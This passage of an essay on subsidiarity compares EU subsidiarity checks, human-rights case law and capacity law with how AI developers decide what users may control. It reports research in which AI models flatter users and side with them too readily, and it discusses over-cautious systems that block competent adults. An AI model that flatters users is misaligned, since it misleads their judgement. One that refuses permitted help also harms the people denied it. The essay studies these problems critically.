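In the 1970s, Congress heard estimates that between a quarter and a third of Native American children were living apart from their families, in foster homes, adoptive homes or institutions. Welfare officials had often mistaken poverty, or a grandmother raising a child, for neglect. In most places, the Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978 gives tribal courts alone the power to decide cases about children who live on a reservation. Elsewhere, a state court can't end a parent's rights until someone has made active efforts to keep the family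 together and has proved beyond reasonable doubt that the child would probably be seriously harmed at home.

The parents know which of them are reliable and how tired everyone is. But people often fail to notice that they are doing a task badly, like the Turkish pupils who scored worse after using a chatbot and didn't think they had learned less. The children would suffer most from a mistake, but they have no say in how the parents judge their own competence. A group's opinion of its own competence deserves the most trust when its members bear the consequences of their own mistakes.

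An inspector from another town would gain nothing from either decision, but he would know less about the playgroup than either side. Inspectors also usually work for an even higher body, so giving them the last word can move power further up, and someone then has to judge the inspector. No arrangement avoids this problem completely, but it helps if whoever finds the parents incompetent doesn't then get to run the playgroup.

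### How national parliaments can object to a European law

In the European Union, the Commission proposes most laws, so it is the first to judge whether the member states could manage without one. The *Protocol on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2016) requires the Commission to justify each draft and send it to the national parliaments. The parliaments have eight weeks to reply with a "reasoned opinion" explaining why the draft breaches subsidiarity. Each parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers.

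National parliaments have 54 votes, two for each of the 27 member states. If a third of the votes (18) are against a draft, the Commission must review it, a procedure known as the "yellow card". For police cooperation and criminal justice, the threshold is a quarter (14). After the review, the Commission may keep, amend or withdraw its proposal, but it must give reasons. The "orange card" applies if more than half the votes are against a draft under the ordinary legislative procedure and the Commission still keeps it. The draft is then rejected if 55% of the governments in the Council, or a majority of those voting in the European Parliament, find that it breaches subsidiarity. Of the two procedures, only the orange card allows anyone other than the Commission to reject a proposal on grounds of subsidiarity, and parliaments have never triggered it.

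They have triggered the yellow card three times:

| Year | Proposal | Votes against (votes needed) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on the right to strike across borders | 19 (18) | The Commission withdrew it, but denied that it breached subsidiarity |
| 2013 | A European public prosecutor | 18 (14) | The Commission kept it, and in 2017 twenty states went ahead without the rest |
| 2016 | Equal pay for workers sent to another member state | 22 (19) | The Commission kept it, and it became law in 2018 |

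The Commission found in its own favour every time, even when it withdrew the strike proposal. It withdrew that proposal because it lacked support among governments and in the European Parliament, so the objections probably counted more as a political signal than as a legal argument. The dispute over the prosecutor ended better than the table suggests, because states that didn't want one could stay out. That is a sensible answer when the lower bodies disagree about whether they need help.

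Parliaments now use the procedure much less. According to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), they sent 84 reasoned opinions in 2013, none in 2019 and 14 in 2024. Sweden's parliament wrote six of those 14, and only eight of the 39 parliaments or chambers wrote any. The most disputed proposal, on taxing large companies, drew six votes. The Commission attributes the low number partly to 2024 being a year of transition between two Commissions, when there are fewer proposals. Perhaps the Commission has also become more careful, or parliaments have learned that a great deal of work in eight weeks usually gets them only a reply. Their joint conference asked for a lower threshold, but the Commission thinks it should stay where it is, as Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports.

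States can also challenge a law at the Union's Court of Justice, and a national parliament can do so through its government. The French National Assembly became the first chamber to do this in 2024, over a law on asylum. By then the Court had never annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity. It has been stricter about proportionality, a related requirement. In October 2024 it struck down a rule that made lorries return to their home country every eight weeks, because the legislators couldn't show that they had enough basic facts to judge whether the rule was proportionate to its aim. The Court didn't have to decide whether the rule was in fact proportionate, so the judges didn't need to know much about haulage.

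### How much the human-rights court leaves to states

The European Court of Human Rights is a third party between a government and someone who complains about it. In *Handyside*, the case about *The Little Red Schoolbook*, the court left the protection of morals largely to Britain, but said that this discretion, called the margin of appreciation, was subject to European supervision, which later cases clarified.

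In *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), Jeffrey Dudgeon of Belfast challenged the law that made sex between men a crime in Northern Ireland. The government replied that it understood the moral climate there better than judges in Strasbourg did. The Court accepted this, but held that a government needs particularly serious reasons to interfere with such an intimate part of private life. It also noted that the authorities had stopped prosecuting men over 21 without any apparent damage to public morals. The judges asked whether the decision belonged to the government at all, rather than whether Belfast or Strasbourg should make it, and left it to Dudgeon.

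The margin is wider where European countries disagree and the matter is less intimate. In *Lautsi v. Italy* (2011), the Court let Italy keep crucifixes in its state schools. Someone who defends the playgroup's right to say grace might welcome that result, but the ruling again left the decision to a state, against the complaint of a mother who wanted a say in what her own children saw every day.

The Court has also begun to consider how a government reached its decision. In *Hirst v. United Kingdom* (2005), it ruled against a ban on voting by convicted prisoners, partly because it saw no evidence that Parliament had ever weighed the ban against the prisoners' rights. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), it voted nine to eight to uphold a ban on political advertising on television, and gave considerable weight to how thoroughly Parliament and the British courts had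 examined the ban. A government can earn deference by showing its reasoning. Since 2021, the preamble to the European Convention on Human Rights has mentioned both subsidiarity and the margin of appreciation.

An obvious weakness of this approach is that a parliament can debate an unpopular minority's rights at length and then violate them. The margin is also hard to predict, because the Court itself decides how wide it is.

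### "Good enough" and "better than the higher body"

A judge also needs a standard. The playgroup might pass if the parents look after the children well enough, or it might have to do at least as well as the town hall would. Article 5(3) of the Union's treaty, reproduced in Lewik's *The Use of Union Competences*, combines the two standards, using "sufficiently" for the states and "better" for the Union. In practice the "better" half gets more attention. The Protocol requires the Commission to use indicators, in numbers where possible, to support its claim that the Union would do better, but no matching rule requires evidence that the states would not do well enough.

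The difference between the two standards grows as the higher body improves. Suppose users face a hundred kinds of decision, their skill at them is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 40 is good enough. By the first standard, users keep about 60 kinds of decision, however good the AI is. By the second, they keep about 50 if the AI scores 50 on everything, 20 if it scores 80, and 5 if it scores 95, even though their own skill hasn't changed. Under the second standard, a mother who has always handled her son's quarrels adequately would lose her claim to handle them when a company released a model that did it better.

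The personalist argument needs only the first standard. If people become fuller persons by making their own decisions, they need to be able to make them with understanding and reasonable care. Mill asked for "a tolerable amount of common sense and experience", and on Wojtyła's account parents can still fulfil themselves by making a clumsy rule with honest care. Neither requirement becomes harder to meet because someone else could do better. A person needs some competence, because a decision she doesn't understand is hardly hers and her mistakes may hurt others.

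One could object that the standard for "good enough" also rises as tools improve. If every other playgroup uses software that warns of allergies, parents who rely on memory may start to look negligent, although they are no more forgetful than before. This seems right when a child is at risk. Better tools raise what we owe to other people, and sometimes a group should have to use them. But the parents could adopt the software and still run the playgroup. There is no similar reason to raise the standard for decisions that mainly concern the person making them, such as whether to forgive a sister.

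When officials weigh a takeover, they should count how far the parents fall short of an adequate result. Once the parents reach it, the chance of further improvement is a reason to offer them advice. If officials instead count the whole gap between the parents' results and what the best available system could achieve, the gain from a takeover will eventually outweigh any fixed value they put on self-direction.

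### When the developer is the judge

An AI developer faces fewer checks than the European Commission. It decides what users can change based on its own view of what they can handle, and national parliaments don't have eight weeks to object, as they do with a Commission proposal. Its interests may also bias its judgment, leading it to underestimate users because it fears a scandal, or to assume that whatever they like is good for them because it wants to keep them.

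Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can write rules for a model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, reworded the popular ones as principles, and trained a model on them. About half of the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model did as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's list, and it showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

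Anthropic then adopted one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models of 2024. Even so, Askell wrote most of the constitution that replaced the company's list in 2026, and after its survey OpenAI chose which of its own rules to change. So the public passed the test, but the companies still decided what to do with its answers. Writing general principles is also a different skill from handling one's own disputes, so the exercise doesn't show how far an individual user can do without the company's judgment.

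Individuals don't always want control. In *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?*, Conwill, Scheirer and Scheirer (2026) studied who should control the data that everyday software collects, which is a question about privacy rather than a model's values. They recorded which companies various programs contacted and showed the results to 16 people. Each participant thought of reasons for control by the company, by a community and by the user, then chose a level as low as possible and as high as necessary. For personal use, all 16 chose the user for chat programs, but only eight did for search engines, where six chose the company. For group use, 10 to 15 chose the community, depending on the type of software.

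Their reasons match the two standards. One participant said he would be just as happy with the original version of Google's search, which used no personal data, so a simpler tool was good enough for him. Most of those who would leave search to the company said collecting data made the service better. People who judge by the second standard may therefore give up control without anyone taking it from them. A personalist would ask them whether better search results were worth it, and in this case they may well be.

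Participants' support for community control is harder to interpret. The interviewer asked them to imagine running a university's computer department or heading a school, so "community control" mostly meant control by whoever was in charge. Some participants worried about employers who would monitor their staff. All the participants were graduate students or employees of one university, and one said she trusted the university with her data because she shared its values so strongly. Conwill and colleagues acknowledge that people with less education or less power might choose differently.

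### Users who prefer to hear that they are right

The strongest evidence against leaving the verdict to users comes from experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter people and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used posts from an online forum where readers vote on who is to blame for a quarrel. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases where the readers had decided against her.

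In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a model over eight turns. For half of them, the model took their side about as often as commercial models do, and for the rest it did so less often. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the more flattering model rated themselves about a point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In separate experiments with imagined quarrels, it made no difference whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. In all the experiments, people trusted the flattering replies more, rated them more highly and were more inclined to come back.

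Nobody knows who was right in those 800 quarrels. The forum's readers can't settle it, since their judgments probably reflect American norms, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted in a preprint with the same title. But people were randomly assigned to models, so the two groups should have been about equally at fault, yet one group came away surer of itself. Rathje and colleagues found something similar for opinions. In their experiment, described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (February 2026), agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and raised their opinion of their own intelligence.

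If people mistake flattery for good advice, their satisfaction can't show that an assistant is helping them to judge. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a record of someone's choices mixes values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, and contains nothing that distinguishes them. Wojtyła made a similar distinction between fulfilment and getting what one wants. The paper proposes that systems should represent people's values in a more structured way, limiting what can count as a value without favouring any particular ideal of life. This might help, but someone has to set those limits, and a developer that did so alone would again be judging its own case.

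The experiments also give some reason to trust users' judgment. The people who talked to the less accommodating model had no special training, yet they were more willing to admit fault than those who talked to the flattering one. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that the flattering model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain part of the difference. Most people can probably think fairly about a quarrel if nobody encourages them to forget the other side. So a company that rewards its model for pleasing users can't then cite their poor judgment as a reason to decide for them.

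### Children and people in crisis

Even a lower standard for competence excludes some people who confide in AI assistants, including some children. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* reports a Pew Research Center finding that 12% of teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance. The surveys asked different questions, but either figure represents a great many children.

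In *Gillick* (1985), Britain's highest court held that a girl under 16 may consent to medical treatment if she fully understands what it involves, even if her mother or doctor might choose more wisely. The test was whether she understood that particular treatment. Similarly, an eight-year-old may be able to decide whether to make up with a friend, while a fifteen-year-old may be unable to judge an offer from a stranger who wants photographs.

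An assistant can rarely tell how old a user is, let alone how much she understands. Parents and schools are better placed to judge, and a developer that lets them set limits for younger children gives them help in the sense of *subsidium*. But parents aren't impartial. If a fifteen-year-old girl asks whether she may stop believing what her family believes, a father who reads every conversation is judging a dispute he is part of. The assistant could suggest other adults she might trust, and it shouldn't secretly report ordinary doubts to him. If she says that someone at home is hurting her, she needs help from outside the family.

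For adults, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales comes close to the "good enough" standard. Everyone must assume that a person can decide until someone shows otherwise. Nobody may treat her as incapable just because her decision is unwise, or before taking all practicable steps to help her decide. Each assessment covers one decision at one time.

A man who tells an assistant that he wants to die may be unable to weigh that decision, and the assistant should try to keep him safe and put him in touch with someone who can help. But that doesn't mean he can't decide next week whether to leave his job. Mistakes about who is in crisis are also common. Suppose one conversation in a thousand involves a crisis, and a detection system detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations it would flag 90 people in crisis and nearly 2,000 others, including novelists,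 nurses and widows. A question or an offer of help does those people little harm. If the system stopped them from discussing the subject, it would treat about 22 competent people as incompetent for each person it protected.

### What the developer should have to show

These cases suggest that the burden of proof should fall on a developer that wants to fix the answer to a question about an adult's own life. It should show both that a cautious default wouldn't be enough and that many users either can't decide adequately even with help or would endanger someone else by their decisions. For the religious fast, it would need evidence of how often a warning fails, not just a list of things that could go wrong. Developers could still refuse help with bombs, since the danger to others is plain. They may need to give evidence about such dangers to a government institute in confidence, because publishing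 it could help an attacker.

Developers should give their reasons in advance. The ECR Group's *Commission must respect limits of EU competences from the outset* quotes one of the group's members complaining that the European Commission has "legislated first and justified subsidiarity later". A developer that trains a model to refuse and only afterwards looks for an explanation would deserve the same complaint. As in the lorry case, outsiders wouldn't need to be experts in training models to see whether the company had any evidence when it made the rule.

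An appeal has to go to someone outside the company. The hospice that wants its assistant to discuss morphine doses could apply to a panel that included patients' groups, religious bodies and critics of the industry, and the company would have to answer within a fixed time. Companies might reasonably fear hundreds of trivial appeals, so the panel could require several organisations to join each appeal. The European experience suggests that if the company may always keep its rule after a review, people will probably give up objecting. The panel should therefore be able to suspend a rule for which the company has no evidence. It shouldn't be able to write a new one, because that would make it another distant body deciding for everyone. A single user can't wait for a panel, but the assistant can at least tell her that it is holding back and where else she might ask.

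The remaining remedy is to help people judge better. When a mother describes a quarrel with another mother, the assistant can ask how the other would tell the story, and still write the letter if she wants it. Schools and parents' groups could practise spotting flattery in examples from the models their members use. The developer would then have to measure whether people's judgement improved, ideally by testing them without the assistant. If most users couldn't tell flattery from advice, the developer could fix a stricter setting for six months, teach them the difference, and then test them again. Those who had learned it should get the choice back, even if a new model by then judged quarrels much better than they did.
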